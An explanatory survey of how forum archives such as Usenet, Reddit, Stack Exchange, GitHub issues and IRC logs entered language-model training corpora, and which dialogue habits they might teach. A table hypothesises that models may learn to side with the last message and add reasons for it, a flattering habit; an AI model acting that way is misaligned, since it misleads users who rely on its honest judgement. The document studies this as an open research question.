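# Threaded Forum Archives in Pretraining Data and the Dialogue Habits of Language Models

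## What a threaded archive is and how a model learns from it

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Some of that writing is discussion text, archived messages that people wrote in reply to one another on Usenet, mailing lists, web forums, Reddit, question-and-answer sites and chat channels. A thread is an opening message and the replies that descend from it. In threads, strangers write to one another, sometimes helpfully and sometimes rudely. An assistant also converses with strangers in writing, so it may pick up some habits from threads. Whether it does depends partly on what the archives contain and partly on which words the model is trained to predict.

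### Usenet, mailing lists, web forums and Reddit

Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis of Duke University conceived Usenet in 1979, and it began running the next year as a network of servers that copy messages to one another. Each message, called an article, is posted to one or more topical newsgroups, such as sci.space. *Netnews Article Format* (Murchison et al., 2009) specifies the format of the header lines that appear above the text. The References line lists the identifiers of earlier articles in the thread, so a program can rebuild the tree of replies. The Newsgroups line lists the groups the article is posted to, and an article posted to more than one is called a crosspost. Replies to a crosspost go to all the same groups unless the poster redirects them with a Followup-To line. Some people crossposted to groups with opposing views to start a fight. A news server keeps a single copy of a crosspost,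 but a collector who saves Usenet group by group can end up with several.

Early Usenet servers did not keep articles for long. Baym (1996), in *Agreements and Disagreements in a Computer-Mediated Discussion*, a study of a soap-opera newsgroup, put the usual limit at two weeks, so old articles survive only where somebody saved them. The saved articles often end in a signature, a few lines about the poster that software adds to every message. *Son of 1036* (Spencer, 2010), a draft Usenet standard eventually published as a historical document, calls for a line of two hyphens and a space before the signature and gives four lines as a common limit on the signature's length. Spencer concedes that posters widely misused the separator, so a cleaning program that looks for it will miss some signatures. Most newsgroups had no moderator to approve articles before they went out.

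A mailing list does much the same job by email, sending each message it receives to every subscriber. Quoting and signatures follow the Usenet pattern. The two archives overlap because Mary Ann Horton at Berkeley began feeding mailing lists from the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, into Usenet in 1980. List archives also have their own debris, in the form of messages not meant for the whole list. Hambridge (1995), in *Netiquette Guidelines*, an etiquette guide for new internet users, warned that automatic replies usually go to every list member and asked readers to send "unsubscribe" messages to the proper address.

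Most web forums show posts in chronological order, regardless of which post each one answers. Each post still responds to something, so a reply tree exists, but the page hides it. To recover the tree, *Thread Reconstruction in Conversational Data using Neural Coherence Models* (2017) takes messages sorted by posting time, scores whole candidate trees for coherence with a neural network, and keeps the best. Chronological order separates a question from its answer whenever someone else posts in between. *Interactional coherence in CMC* (Herring, 1999), a survey of research on computer-mediated communication, reported a high degree of this "disrupted adjacency", along with overlapping exchanges and topics that decay. The disruption is extreme in busy chat channels, where lines from several conversations appear in order of arrival.

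*The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) contains 651 million submissions (opening posts) and 5.6 billion comments from June 2005 to April 2019. Each comment is stored with the identifiers of its submission and the message it directly answers, which preserves the tree of replies. In five Reddit communities that *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) sampled, an average of 66.3% of comments replied to another comment, with a range from 48% to 76%. On Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, the average was 6.4%.

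Readers vote Reddit messages up or down, and messages with higher scores appear nearer the top, as *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) describes. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, with some noise that Reddit adds to frustrate spam bots. It gives corpus builders a rough measure of what a community liked, which Usenet never had. Volunteer moderators remove comments and ban users, but their logs are private, according to *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022). The archived data contain only a marker in place of a removed message, as *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) notes. An archive can therefore include an angry reply without the insult that provoked it.

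### Posting styles

Someone who replies by email or on Usenet has to decide where to put the reply relative to the quoted message. *Reply Posting Guidelines*, an internet draft (Bambenek, 2002), defines top-posting as a reply above the quoted original and bottom-posting as a reply below it. In an interleaved reply, the writer splits the original into pieces and answers each one directly below it. Interleaving was the main style on Usenet. Top-posting spread with office email, where many programs copy the whole original into the reply and place the cursor above it.

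Quoted lines conventionally begin with ">", and in nested quoting, where one quotation contains another, each level adds a mark. *The Text/Plain Format and DelSp Parameters* (Gellens, 2004), a technical standard for email text, defines the depth of a quotation as the number of marks. Under the standard, ">>" has depth two, while "> >" has depth one and quotes a line that happens to start with ">", though most mail programs treat them alike.

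Spencer urged posters to trim quotations to the minimum but opposed software that enforced it. Some older programs had refused articles with more quoted lines than new ones, so posters padded short replies or switched to a quoting style the program could not detect. Archives from those years presumably contain the padding. Spencer also warned readers not to trust the "Ana wrote:" lines that introduce quotations, because editing often deletes or misplaces them.

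### One exchange in three forms

Take an invented exchange. Ana asks why her bread is flat, Ben answers curtly, and Cho answers Ben. As bottom-posted Usenet text, with most headers left out, it consists of three articles:

```
From: Ana
Newsgroups: example.baking
Subject: Flat bread

My bread comes out flat. Is the yeast dead?

================================================

From: Ben
Newsgroups: example.baking
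Subject: Re: Flat bread

Ana wrote:
> My bread comes out flat. Is the yeast dead?

Probably. Did you even read the date on the packet?

================================================

From: Cho
Newsgroups: example.baking
Subject: Re: Flat bread

Ben wrote:
> Ana wrote:
>> My bread comes out flat. Is the yeast dead?
>
> Probably. Did you even read the date on the packet?

Be nice. Cold water slows yeast down too.

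-- 
Cho, baking since 1987
```

A flat forum page puts the quotations in boxes. The software in this version copies only the message that the writer directly answers:

```
FLAT BREAD                                  page 1 of 1

#1 Ana
   My bread comes out flat. Is the yeast dead?

#2 Ben
   +---------------------------------------------------+
   | Ana: My bread comes out flat. Is the yeast dead?  |
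   +---------------------------------------------------+
   Probably. Did you even read the date on the packet?

#3 Cho
   +---------------------------------------------------+
   | Ben: Probably. Did you even read the date on the  |
   | packet?                                           |
   +---------------------------------------------------+
   Be nice. Cold water slows yeast down too.
```

On Reddit nobody needs to quote, because the indentation shows what each comment answers:

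```
Flat bread (Ana, 12 points)
My bread comes out flat. Is the yeast dead?
 |
 +-- Ben, 3 points
     Probably. Did you even read the date on the packet?
      |
      +-- Cho, 9 points
          Be nice. Cold water slows yeast down too.
```

A model trains on a single string, so someone has to turn the tree into one, a step called linearisation. Three messages in a row have only one sensible order. But if a fourth person answered Ana directly, the corpus builder would have to either put that answer after Cho's comment, where it would seem to reply to Cho, or make a separate string for each branch, which would repeat Ana's question.

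### The next-token loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss for a string of tokens x_1 to x_T is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

with the sum running over every position t from 1 to T. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69 and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to bring the total down across the corpus.

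The formula has no term for who is speaking, so the model is trained to predict everything in the Usenet version of the exchange: Ana's question, Ben's jab and Cho's rebuke, as well as the header lines, the ">" marks and the boast about baking since 1987. Pretraining therefore produces a base model that has been trained on all three people's parts. Given a page that ends with Ana's question, it may continue with a helpful answer, a sneer, or an answer followed by Ana's thanks and a quarrel between two other people.

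Quoted words count toward the training loss each time they occur. Ana's question appears three times in the Usenet version, twice on the forum page and once on Reddit. How much a repeat adds to the loss depends on how the corpus builder divides the archive. If all three articles are in one string, the original is already in the context when the quotation begins, and a model that has learned to copy will predict the quoted words almost perfectly. The repeat then adds very little to the loss, and the model mainly has left to learn when to start and stop copying. If each article is a separate document, Ben's reply opens with Ana's words, and the model has to predict them without an earlier copy in the context.

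Posting style also matters because the model predicts each token only from earlier ones. If Ben had top-posted, his answer would come before the question, and the model would have to predict "Probably" without the question as context, then predict the question from its answer. Interleaved replies put each point before its response and alternate between two writers in short passages, so they are the closest of the three styles to a conversation.

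Unlike pretraining, post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, usually trains the model to produce only the assistant's words. Developers start with example dialogues that mark where each turn begins, and they give the assistant's tokens a weight of one in the loss and all other tokens a weight of zero. The user's words serve only as context. If a developer made Ana the user and rewrote Cho's advice as the assistant's turn, only that advice would count toward the loss. Later stages also target the assistant's text, using preference judgements, in which people or other models compare replies, and reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of replies that score well. A habit in a base model must therefore come from pretraining, but the same habit in a finished assistant could have been learned in post-training or left over from pretraining.

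### Flaming, and the habits that threads might teach

The best-known bad behavior in threads is flaming, which generally means hostile and aggressive interaction through text on a computer. O'Sullivan and Flanagin (2003), in *Reconceptualizing 'flaming' and other problematic messages*, complained that the field still lacked a precise definition. *Polemical discourse on the net* (2010) cites a 1998 definition by Kayany that covers swearing, name-calling, ridicule and insults against a person, and then separates profanity from hostility that grows out of a conflict and escalates it. The distinction matters for training data because a filter that looks for swear words would catch much of the profanity but miss Ben's "Did you even read the date". That line contains no swear words, but it could easily start a flame war, an exchange of insults that takes over a thread.

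Quotation also keeps insults in circulation. Baym reproduces an article from a Star Trek newsgroup in April 1993 in which a poster quotes an attack on his intelligence in full, then returns the insult and mocks the attacker's spelling, so a single article contains the hostility of both. The soap-opera group was more civil. Baym examined 524 of its messages about one storyline and counted 70 agreements and 51 disagreements; the other 77% were neither. The disagreements were, if anything, softened more than the agreements. Women made up 72% of the participants, which was unusual for Usenet at the time, and Baym thinks that gender and topic both shaped the tone, so this group is no more typical of Usenet than the Star Trek one.

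A dialogue habit is a regular pattern in how a model responds during a conversation. The table pairs six habits with thread features that might cause them. Each pairing is a hypothesis to test, and the research on human posters cannot settle any of them.

| Dialogue habit | What it would look like in a model | Thread feature that might cause it (hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Very short replies that leave the background unstated | Quotations or indentation supply the context, so a reply can be brief |
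| Tone | Rudeness in answer to rudeness | Flames that draw further flames |
| Agreement | Siding with the last message and adding reasons for it | Replies that open with "I agree"; votes for what a community already believes |
| Quoting | Repeating the user's message before answering it | Nested quoting and quote boxes |
| Keeping to one speaker | Writing the user's next message as well as its own | Several authors in one document, with unreliable attribution lines |
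| Ending the exchange | Running on after the answer, or stopping without a close | Threads that simply stop; signatures that follow the last sentence |

Some of these habits have other obvious explanations. Agreement is the clearest case. Of the agreements that Baym coded, 67% contained an explicit marker such as "I agree", but a model may also learn to agree during post-training if the people who judge its replies prefer those that agree with them. The evidence on how people end conversations is mixed. Hambridge told people in live one-to-one sessions always to say goodbye, but told people on mailing lists and newsgroups to avoid "gratuitous replies to replies", so a model could pick up either custom depending on the archive.

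Finding a habit in a model does not show where it came from. To test a possible source, researchers can run an ablation, an experiment in which they train otherwise identical models with one ingredient changed or removed. If a model trained without forum text still repeats the user's question before answering, forum text is not necessary for that habit.

Deduplication, which removes exact or near copies of text from a corpus before training, complicates the test for quoting in particular. A program that compares whole messages would keep both Ben's article and Cho's, while one that searches for shorter repeated passages might cut Ana's quoted question from both.

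## Which forum archives entered training corpora

Psychologists trained a language model on Usenet more than 25 years before ChatGPT. In February 1995, Kevin Lund and Curt Burgess collected 131 million words of newsgroup articles, which became the HAL corpus. Their model counted how often each word appeared near every other word and used the counts to represent the word's meaning. "Cat" and "dog" appear near similar words, so their counts are similar. The model could not write a reply. *Testimole-Conversational* (Rinaldi, Varvara and Patti, 2026) reports that researchers valued Usenet because it was conversational and covered a wide range of topics, reasons that would be familiar today. HAL later grew to 320 million words. Most other early Usenet corpora were much smaller. One that Matt Mahoney compiled in 2000 had 53,245 articles.

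Cyrus Shaoul and Chris Westbury of the University of Alberta collected articles on a larger scale, from 47,860 English-language newsgroups between October 2005 and January 2011. VARIENG's *A reduced redundancy USENET corpus (WestLabUSENET)*, an entry in a University of Helsinki catalogue of corpora, gives the size as 6.09 billion words in 22.8 million texts, or about 267 words per text. Rinaldi and colleagues give more than seven billion words, but the catalogue has an exact word count and is probably more reliable. The compilers skipped newsgroups for binary files, such as programs and pictures, and removed some of the repetition, but left in spelling mistakes, advertisements, spam and vulgar language. They released the corpus for free in 2013 for people building computational models of language.

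### Reddit's votes and Reddit's comments

Model developers have used Reddit both as training text and as a way to choose web pages. OpenAI used it to choose pages for WebText, the corpus behind its 2019 model GPT-2. It collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, treating votes as a sign that a page was worth including. WebText could therefore include an upvoted news article but not the Reddit comments about it.

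Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) borrowed the method of choosing web pages by Reddit links and votes for part of the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English text from the research group EleutherAI. One of its 22 sources, OpenWebText2, consists of pages that people linked to on Reddit up to 2020. It makes up 10% of the Pile's training text, counting repeated passes over some sources. None of the 22 sources is a collection of Reddit comments, so a model trained on the Pile would see few Reddit conversations. "Trained on Reddit" can refer to the linked pages or to the comments, but only the comments are discussion text.

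*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an English corpus of about three trillion tokens, which the Allen Institute for AI published so that outsiders could study pretraining data. Its Reddit portion comes from the Pushshift archive and contains about 378 million submissions and comments from December 2005 to March 2023. The paper's summary table lists this portion as 89 billion of 3,059 billion tokens, or 2.9%, but a later section lists 80 billion, which would be 2.6%.

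Dolma's 378 million Reddit messages are a small part of what people wrote on the site. Pushshift already had about 6.25 billion submissions and comments by April 2019, and Dolma's total is only 6% of that number, even though it covers four more years. Soldaini and colleagues dropped short, low-scoring and removed messages, among others, and stored each remaining message as a separate document. Dolma's Reddit portion therefore consists mostly of longer comments that readers liked, separated from the messages those comments answered.

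### Help sites, chat logs and code discussions

Four of the Pile's sources are records of people writing to one another online. The largest is Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, at 32.2 GiB. Ubuntu IRC adds 5.5 GiB of logs from public chat channels about the Ubuntu operating system. Hacker News, where users comment on links about computing and start-ups, adds 3.9 GiB of comment trees. The smallest source is 0.9 GiB of office email from the energy company Enron, which includes replies but was never a public forum. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) explains that the email became available through the investigation into Enron's accounting. A training run on the Pile uses all four sources twice, which brings their combined share of the training data to 6.8%.

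Gao and colleagues hoped that Stack Exchange would make models better at answering questions. They included Hacker News because they believed its comment trees offered "high quality dialogue and debate on niche topics", and the chat logs because people write more spontaneously in real time.

The average document of Ubuntu IRC chat logs in the Pile is 545 KiB, compared with 6 KiB for the Pile as a whole. At the Pile's average of 0.29 tokens per byte, 545 KiB is about 160,000 tokens. Models of the time could process only a few thousand tokens at once, so they trained on slices of log that usually began and ended mid-conversation. Models trained on the Pile include GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia, and EleutherAI publicly released the weights of all three.

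Programmers also hold long discussions on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. In an issue, someone reports a fault or asks for a change, and others reply. In a pull request, someone proposes specific changes to the code, and others comment on them. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on a model for writing code, reports about 30.9 million of these conversations in its training data. They total 54.4 GB and 7.1% of the mix, more than C# or TypeScript code.

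The StarCoder developers cleaned the conversations with some care:

- They removed the text that email programs add when somebody answers an issue by email.
- They removed comments from bots, which accounted for 17% of all events in the threads. That step alone left 14.7% of the issues empty.
- They took the number of participants as a sign of quality. They kept conversations between two or more people, and kept one-person threads only if these were fairly short.
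- They replaced each username with a number showing the person's place in the conversation.

The numbering protects privacy and still lets a model tell speakers apart. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which describes the successor model, lists special markers for the start of an issue, the start of each comment and the closing of the issue. Other markers identify which comment a code reviewer is answering. Usenet text does not mark the start of a turn or the end of an exchange as explicitly.

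The StarCoder data are still in use. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a March 2026 model trained partly on a subset of StarCoderData. The full dataset includes the 54 GB of GitHub issues.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, set out to build a large corpus entirely from text in the public domain or under an open licence. Much online discussion fails that test, but three archives passed:

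- Stack Exchange users publish under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse. Each document in the corpus contains a question, its answers and the comments on both, with the accepted answer first and the others in order of votes.
- GitHub comments fall under the licence of the project they belong to. The researchers gathered about 177 million threads going back to 2011 and kept those from projects with a suitable licence.
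- The Ubuntu chat logs are in the public domain. The corpus covers 2004 to March 2025 and treats one day in one channel as a document, so the average document that survived filtering is about 23 KB, a small fraction of its length in the Pile.

The table lists the discussion sources in all four corpora. Sizes for StarCoder, Dolma and the Common Pile are after filtering. The figure for Dolma is a share of the corpus as published, and the others are shares of the training mix after the developers chose how often to repeat each source.

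| Corpus and release date | Discussion source | Size | Share | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 2021 | Stack Exchange | 32.2 GiB | 5.13% | Gao and colleagues |
| The Pile, 2021 | Ubuntu IRC | 5.5 GiB | 0.88% | Gao and colleagues |
| The Pile, 2021 | Hacker News | 3.9 GiB | 0.62% | Gao and colleagues |
| The Pile, 2021 | Enron email | 0.9 GiB | 0.14% | Gao and colleagues |
| StarCoder, 2023 | GitHub issues and pull requests | 54.4 GB | 7.09% | *StarCoder* |
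| Dolma, 2024 | Reddit | 339 GB | 2.9% | Soldaini and colleagues |
| Common Pile, 2025 | Stack Exchange | 89.7 GB | 13.47% | Kandpal and colleagues |
| Common Pile, 2025 | GitHub issues and pull requests | 40.4 GB | 6.06% | Kandpal and colleagues |
| Common Pile, 2025 | Ubuntu IRC | 5.3 GB | 0.79% | Kandpal and colleagues |

The three discussion sources' share of the Common Pile depends on when it is measured. They make up 2.2% of the corpus by size before filtering and 7.4% after filtering, which removed most of the source code and a third of the patents. In the mix that Kandpal and colleagues used to train their model, Comma, they make up 20.3%, or about 203 billion of 999 billion tokens. This last increase comes from repetition, since the mix included each discussion archive six times but only a quarter of the patents.

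To set these weights, Kandpal and colleagues trained small models on individual sources and compared their scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. They assumed that the smallest sources were good. The procedure did not measure whether a source made a model better or worse at conversation. For the final stretch of Comma's training, about 38 billion tokens of what they considered their best text, they kept Stack Exchange at 15% and dropped both the GitHub threads and the chat logs, so the human exchanges in this stretch were largely questions with ranked answers.

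The Common Pile's licensing rule also affects the kinds of conversation it contains. Two of its three discussion archives are about software. The third, Stack Exchange, covers subjects as varied as gardening and Buddhism, but its format discourages small talk. Kandpal and colleagues note that the Common Pile has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports. A model trained on it would get many examples of people solving problems together but few of casual conversation.

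### Usenet and the unlabelled forum text in web crawls

None of the four corpora in the table lists Usenet as a source. Size and price do not explain its absence, since the Westbury Lab's Usenet corpus had been free to download for about eight years when the Pile came out. At the ratio of bytes to words in Dolma's Reddit text, that corpus would take up roughly 29 GB, nearly as much as Stack Exchange does in the Pile. The builders of the Pile or Dolma could have added it, but the Common Pile's licensing rule would probably have kept it out because the copyright belongs to the people who wrote the articles, not the compilers. HAL is a clear case of a language model trained directly on Usenet, but it was a model of word meanings and has little in common with a chatbot.

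Usenet text can still reach a model through the web. Deja News, and later Google Groups, displayed newsgroup articles as web pages, and many mailing lists publish their archives the same way. A crawler, a program that saves web pages in bulk, may collect these pages. The corpus builder then documents the text as coming from a web crawl, without mentioning Usenet.

How a forum archive enters a corpus affects what a model can learn from it. Someone who adds Usenet directly can keep whole articles, with header lines, ">" marks and signatures. A web copy has been formatted by the website and then passes through software that tries to separate the main text of a page from its menus and advertisements. Either step may drop names or the marks that show quoted text. If the names disappeared from the flat forum page in the baking example, Ana's question, Ben's jab and Cho's rebuke would read as if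 one person had written them.

Web crawls contain a great deal of text from all kinds of forums. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) examined the English part of HPLT v2, a collection drawn from the Internet Archive and from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. A classifier had sorted the documents by register, a kind of text defined by its situation of use. About 314 billion tokens fell under "interactive discussion", which mainly means discussion forums. That is three and a half times as much as Dolma's Reddit portion.

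The share of the web this represents is harder to estimate. The classifier scores each document on nine main registers and assigns every label that scores at least 0.4, so a document can have several labels or none. The token counts for the nine registers add up to 2,849 billion, and interactive discussion accounts for 11% of that. This total counts some documents more than once and omits unlabeled ones, so 11% is only a rough estimate. The classifier also makes mistakes, and might easily label a forum thread about fixing a tap as "how-to instructions" instead.

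Common Crawl supplies 2,479 billion of Dolma's tokens. If 11% of them were discussion text, Dolma would contain about 270 billion tokens of it outside the Reddit portion, three times as many as inside. The true number could be quite different, because the web pages Soldaini and colleagues used for Dolma were filtered more heavily than the version of HPLT v2 that Myntti and colleagues used. Still, a model trained on Dolma without Reddit would have plenty of other forum threads to learn from, so removing Reddit would test only the effect of one archive in one format.

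Most developers could not easily find those threads to remove them. Rinaldi and colleagues point out that general web corpora include forum discussions but do not always come with the information needed to identify them. HPLT v2 is unusual in having register labels that help with this, but they group a busy motoring forum with a web copy of an old newsgroup, so they cannot be used to estimate how much Usenet arrived through crawls.

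### Two new archives

People are still adding to the supply of old discussion text. In February 2026, Rinaldi and colleagues described TestiMole-Conversational, which contains 29.6 billion words of Italian discussion from 1996 to 2024, about 23 billion from web forums and 7 billion from Usenet. The corpus comes to about 82 billion tokens, slightly fewer than Dolma's Reddit portion.

The researchers wrote separate scripts for many of the forums and ran them from February to May 2024. They report that a laptop from 2006 was powerful enough because their home internet connection was the bottleneck. The corpus's forum portion has 468 million posts in 25 million threads, an average of 18.5 per thread, while its Usenet portion has 89 million posts in 14.5 million threads, an average of about 6. Italian Usenet peaked in 2003 and the forums in 2008, at least in the material that was still online.

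Politics is the largest Usenet topic, and the newsgroup it.politica alone provides around 6% of the text. The technology forum hwupgrade provides about 15% of the forum text. Rinaldi and colleagues suggest that a model could learn from moderators how to handle heated discussions, but nobody can judge this from the corpus alone. Italian Usenet was mostly unmoderated, and the researchers left insults and profanity in the data so that others could study hate speech.

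TestiMole records each post's thread title and position in the thread, but not which message the post answers. Forum pages usually didn't show that information, but Usenet articles included it in the References line, so the corpus has lost it for Usenet posts.

The other new archive is a Usenet corpus of 103.1 billion tokens in 408 million posts from 1980 to 2013. A seller using the name OwnedByDanes advertises it on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data. A sample of about 65,000 posts is free to download for non-commercial use, and anyone who wants the rest has to negotiate a licence. The dataset card lists no buyers.

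If the seller's figures are right, this corpus is slightly larger than Dolma's Reddit portion and far larger than the Westbury Lab's corpus. More than half of the tokens, 58.8 billion, come from the alt.* newsgroups, which covered almost any topic. The comp.* groups on computing contribute 10.3 billion, and the talk.* groups, which existed for debate, contribute 1.3 billion. The seller first removed groups for binary files and pornography, then cleaned individual posts, which removed only 0.11% of what was left. The sample still contains recruiters' mass-produced job advertisements and at least one post that is little more than obscene abuse.

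The card advertises "threaded discussions", but the listed fields are the text, newsgroup, date, subject, author and post identifier. There is no References field, so a buyer would have to guess at the reply tree from subject lines, dates and quotations.

The quotations may be missing too. According to the card, the seller kept quoted lines that begin with ">". Yet most of the replies in the displayed sample have no such lines, even where an introduction such as "Ana wrote:" is still there. Quotations that use a different mark, such as ":" or "|", often survive. This pattern would make sense if a program had deleted every line that starts with ">". Applied to Ben's article in the baking example, it would leave this:

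```
Ana wrote:

Probably. Did you even read the date on the packet?
```

Posts like this, in large numbers, would be poor training data for teaching a model to tell speakers apart, because replies appear under the name of the person they were addressed to. The full corpus may be in better condition than the sample, which is worth checking before buying it.

### Who may use the archives

For a long time, developers could download most large archives without asking the people who wrote or hosted them, but that has become harder. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that the number of websites blocking AI companies' crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023. Copyright complaints have also led to takedowns of the Pile.

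Stack Exchange tightened access even though the licence on its users' posts permits reuse. Until July 2024 it regularly posted complete copies of its sites to the Internet Archive. It now gives a download link to logged-in users of each site, so nobody can get the data for sites that have closed. Kandpal and colleagues found that many older questions were also missing from the new downloads. They had to combine copies that volunteers uploaded in December 2024 with the last official release.

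Hacker News is available in several public datasets, but its conversations have no open licence. Kandpal and colleagues left it out because they could not confirm that the people distributing the data had the right to license it. They have a similar reservation about corpora such as Dolma, whose licence covers the collection but leaves the copyright in each document with whoever wrote it. The seller of the Usenet corpus also claims rights in the compilation, arguing that cleaning and selecting the posts took substantial work. By the same reasoning, a licence from the seller would not settle the rights of the people who wrote the posts.

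The terms for TestiMole are narrower. Rinaldi and colleagues collected the posts for research and plan to share them, case by case, only with researchers who sign a non-commercial agreement. A company could not rely on those terms to train a commercial assistant in Italian.

Reddit has started to charge for its archive. In 2023 it cut off Pushshift's general access to new posts, shortly after the period that Dolma covers. In 2024 it announced agreements that give Google and OpenAI access to its content. It sued Anthropic in June 2025, and the search company Perplexity and several data-scraping firms in October 2025, accusing them of taking content without permission. The agreements with Google and OpenAI do not show how much Reddit text went into pretraining, since a company can also use the text to look up answers to current questions.

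### What closed laboratories withhold

Every share in the table comes from a project that published its data or at least described it in detail. The companies behind the most widely used assistants have been much less open. Soldaini and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disclosed little or nothing about the pretraining data for GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude, including its size and sources. Soldaini and colleagues also found that the developers of the downloadable models Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen had neither shared their training data nor described it well enough for others to reproduce it.

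Meta documented the data for its first LLaMA model but did not release it, and Falcon's developers released part of theirs. But for GPT-4 and the early Claude models, outsiders could not tell whether discussion text made up 1% or 30% of the training data.

To work out what a model could have learned from threads, researchers need more than a list of sources and their sizes. Going by raw size, Stack Exchange, GitHub and Ubuntu IRC would make up 2% of Comma's training data, but their real share was 20%. Researchers also need to know how many times the model went through each archive, which messages the filters removed, and whether replies appeared next to the messages they answered.

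## Chatbots trained mainly on forum threads

Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups trained chatbots mostly on archived forum threads and described how they converted the threads into training data. Current assistants are far more capable, but these older systems are still useful for studying dialogue habits. Discussion text made up most of their training data, so its effects should be easy to recognise.

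### Flashback-GPT

Flashback is a Swedish web forum that opened in 1996. Its users discuss computers, politics and sport, but it is best known for anonymous threads about drugs, prostitution and conspiracy theories. In *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model*, Norlund and Stenbom (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a complete, unfiltered copy of the forum from September 2020. The copy contained 55 million posts in just under two million threads, totaling 23.5 GB of text.

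Flashback shows posts in chronological order, so its users often quote the post they are answering. Norlund and Stenbom kept these quotations because they carry context readers need. Each training record starts with the forum section and the thread title, followed by the posts, each under a username. Each quotation follows the Swedish word for "quote" and the name of the person quoted. In one record about cooling a computer, the second user quotes the first user's entire post before answering it.

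A record could contain at most 400 tokens, or roughly four posts of average length at about four bytes per token. The average thread has 28 posts. Most long threads therefore became several records, and the model usually processed posts without the start of the discussion.

Flashback-GPT often failed to quote earlier posts correctly. Norlund and Stenbom give neither a rate nor a cause, but the short records are one possible reason. When a post quotes an earlier record, the model has no original to copy, which may teach it to invent plausible quotations. Training the same model on longer records would test this.

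Flashback-GPT also tended to write lines such as "duplicate thread, locking //mod", which moderators often post on the forum. This habit is the easiest to trace to its source, because few other kinds of text contain the phrase. A model trained to predict everyone in a thread, including moderators, would be expected to produce such lines.

Norlund and Stenbom tested how well the model could take part in a forum, using 120 threads from 12 sections that it had not seen. They kept the first two or three posts of each thread and had the model write a replacement for the last of these. Two groups of three annotators then read a mix of original and altered threads. For each thread, they judged whether anything suggested that a person had not written the last post, and whether that post added information. Each group's majority answer was used.

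| Annotators' verdict | Flashback-GPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 68% | 95% |
| Informative | 48% | 83% |
| Both | 46% | 83% |

These figures are for a model whose most forum-like habits were suppressed. Norlund and Stenbom banned certain words, such as "mod", and prevented the model from quoting or repeating any three-token sequence from the thread or its own reply. Annotators were instructed to mark a moderator's notice about locking a thread as uninformative, so the ban on "mod" probably raised the model's informativeness score.

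Annotators said that Flashback-GPT gave short, straight answers and expressed its opinions less than people did. It sometimes misunderstood the question completely. In a mathematics thread, someone asks how to solve 5 sin 4x = 3 sin 2x, and another user points out the identity that solves it. Flashback-GPT then replies in the tone of a forum regular helping with homework, but its advice to multiply both sides by cos(a) doesn't help.

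The model did not obviously do better on subjects with more training text. The sections on society, politics, and culture and media supplied 41% of the posts, yet the model scored below its average in all three. With only about ten threads per section, this could easily be due to chance.

### From reply chains to training examples

Reddit's reply trees record who answered whom, even without quotations, but people who built chatbots from them had to decide how to split each tree into examples. Suppose a fourth person in the baking thread, Dee, also answers Ana directly.

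*DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) treated each branch of a thread, from the opening post to the final reply, as one conversation. The baking thread would become two conversations, one with Ana, Ben and Cho and the other with Ana and Dee. The model learned to predict every message except the opening one, which served as context. A reply on several branches therefore counts toward the loss once for each branch. If five people had separately replied to Ben's jab to scold him, the model would have trained on the jab five times. The method gives extra weight to comments that draw many replies, whether those comments are helpful or infuriating.

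The Microsoft researchers collected 147 million of these conversations from 2005 to 2017. They removed examples that contained links or had more than 200 words, and replies that matched a list of offensive phrases. They also left out many communities likely to be offensive, and removed the blandest replies, which consisted almost entirely of very common three-word sequences.

Some versions of DialoGPT started from GPT-2, which had already been trained on web pages. Others were trained from scratch on Reddit conversations alone. At 345 million parameters and above, replies from both kinds overlapped with real Reddit replies about equally. General web text apparently made little difference to the overlap score, which measures shared words rather than conversation quality.

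Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) introduced Google's Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They turned each reply into a separate training example, with up to seven earlier messages as context. The model predicts each reply in only one example, however many people answer it. The baking thread would give three examples, in which the model predicts Ben's, Cho's and Dee's replies.

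Adiwardana and colleagues treated quotations in the opposite way from Norlund and Stenbom. They deleted copies of the parent message and discarded replies that overlapped heavily with it. They also discarded any message that appeared more than 100 times, and whenever they removed a message, they also removed all the replies below it. This left 867 million examples containing 40 billion words of what they call "public domain social media conversations".

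Facebook's BlenderBot used a similar method on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, with the context limited to 128 tokens. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) observed that Reddit contains group discussions rather than direct two-person conversations, and that the data was still noisy after filtering. They therefore added a second training stage, called fine-tuning, on about 460,000 messages that paid workers had written in two-person chats. The workers played a character, listened to someone describe an emotional experience, or discussed a topic with the help of Wikipedia.

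Google pretrained a later model, LaMDA, on both conversations and ordinary web documents. *LaMDA* (2022) reports 1.12 billion dialogues, averaging 12 messages each, and nearly three billion other documents. The full set had 1.56 trillion words, almost 40 times as many as Meena's.

*Dialog Inpainting* (2022), another Google project, reused a LaMDA dataset called PublicDialog. The paper describes it as conversations mined from public forums, then scored and filtered with LaMDA's own quality and safety models. Many had more than two speakers, and most were only two turns long, so a model trained on a dataset like this sees few examples of a conversation continuing past the first reply.

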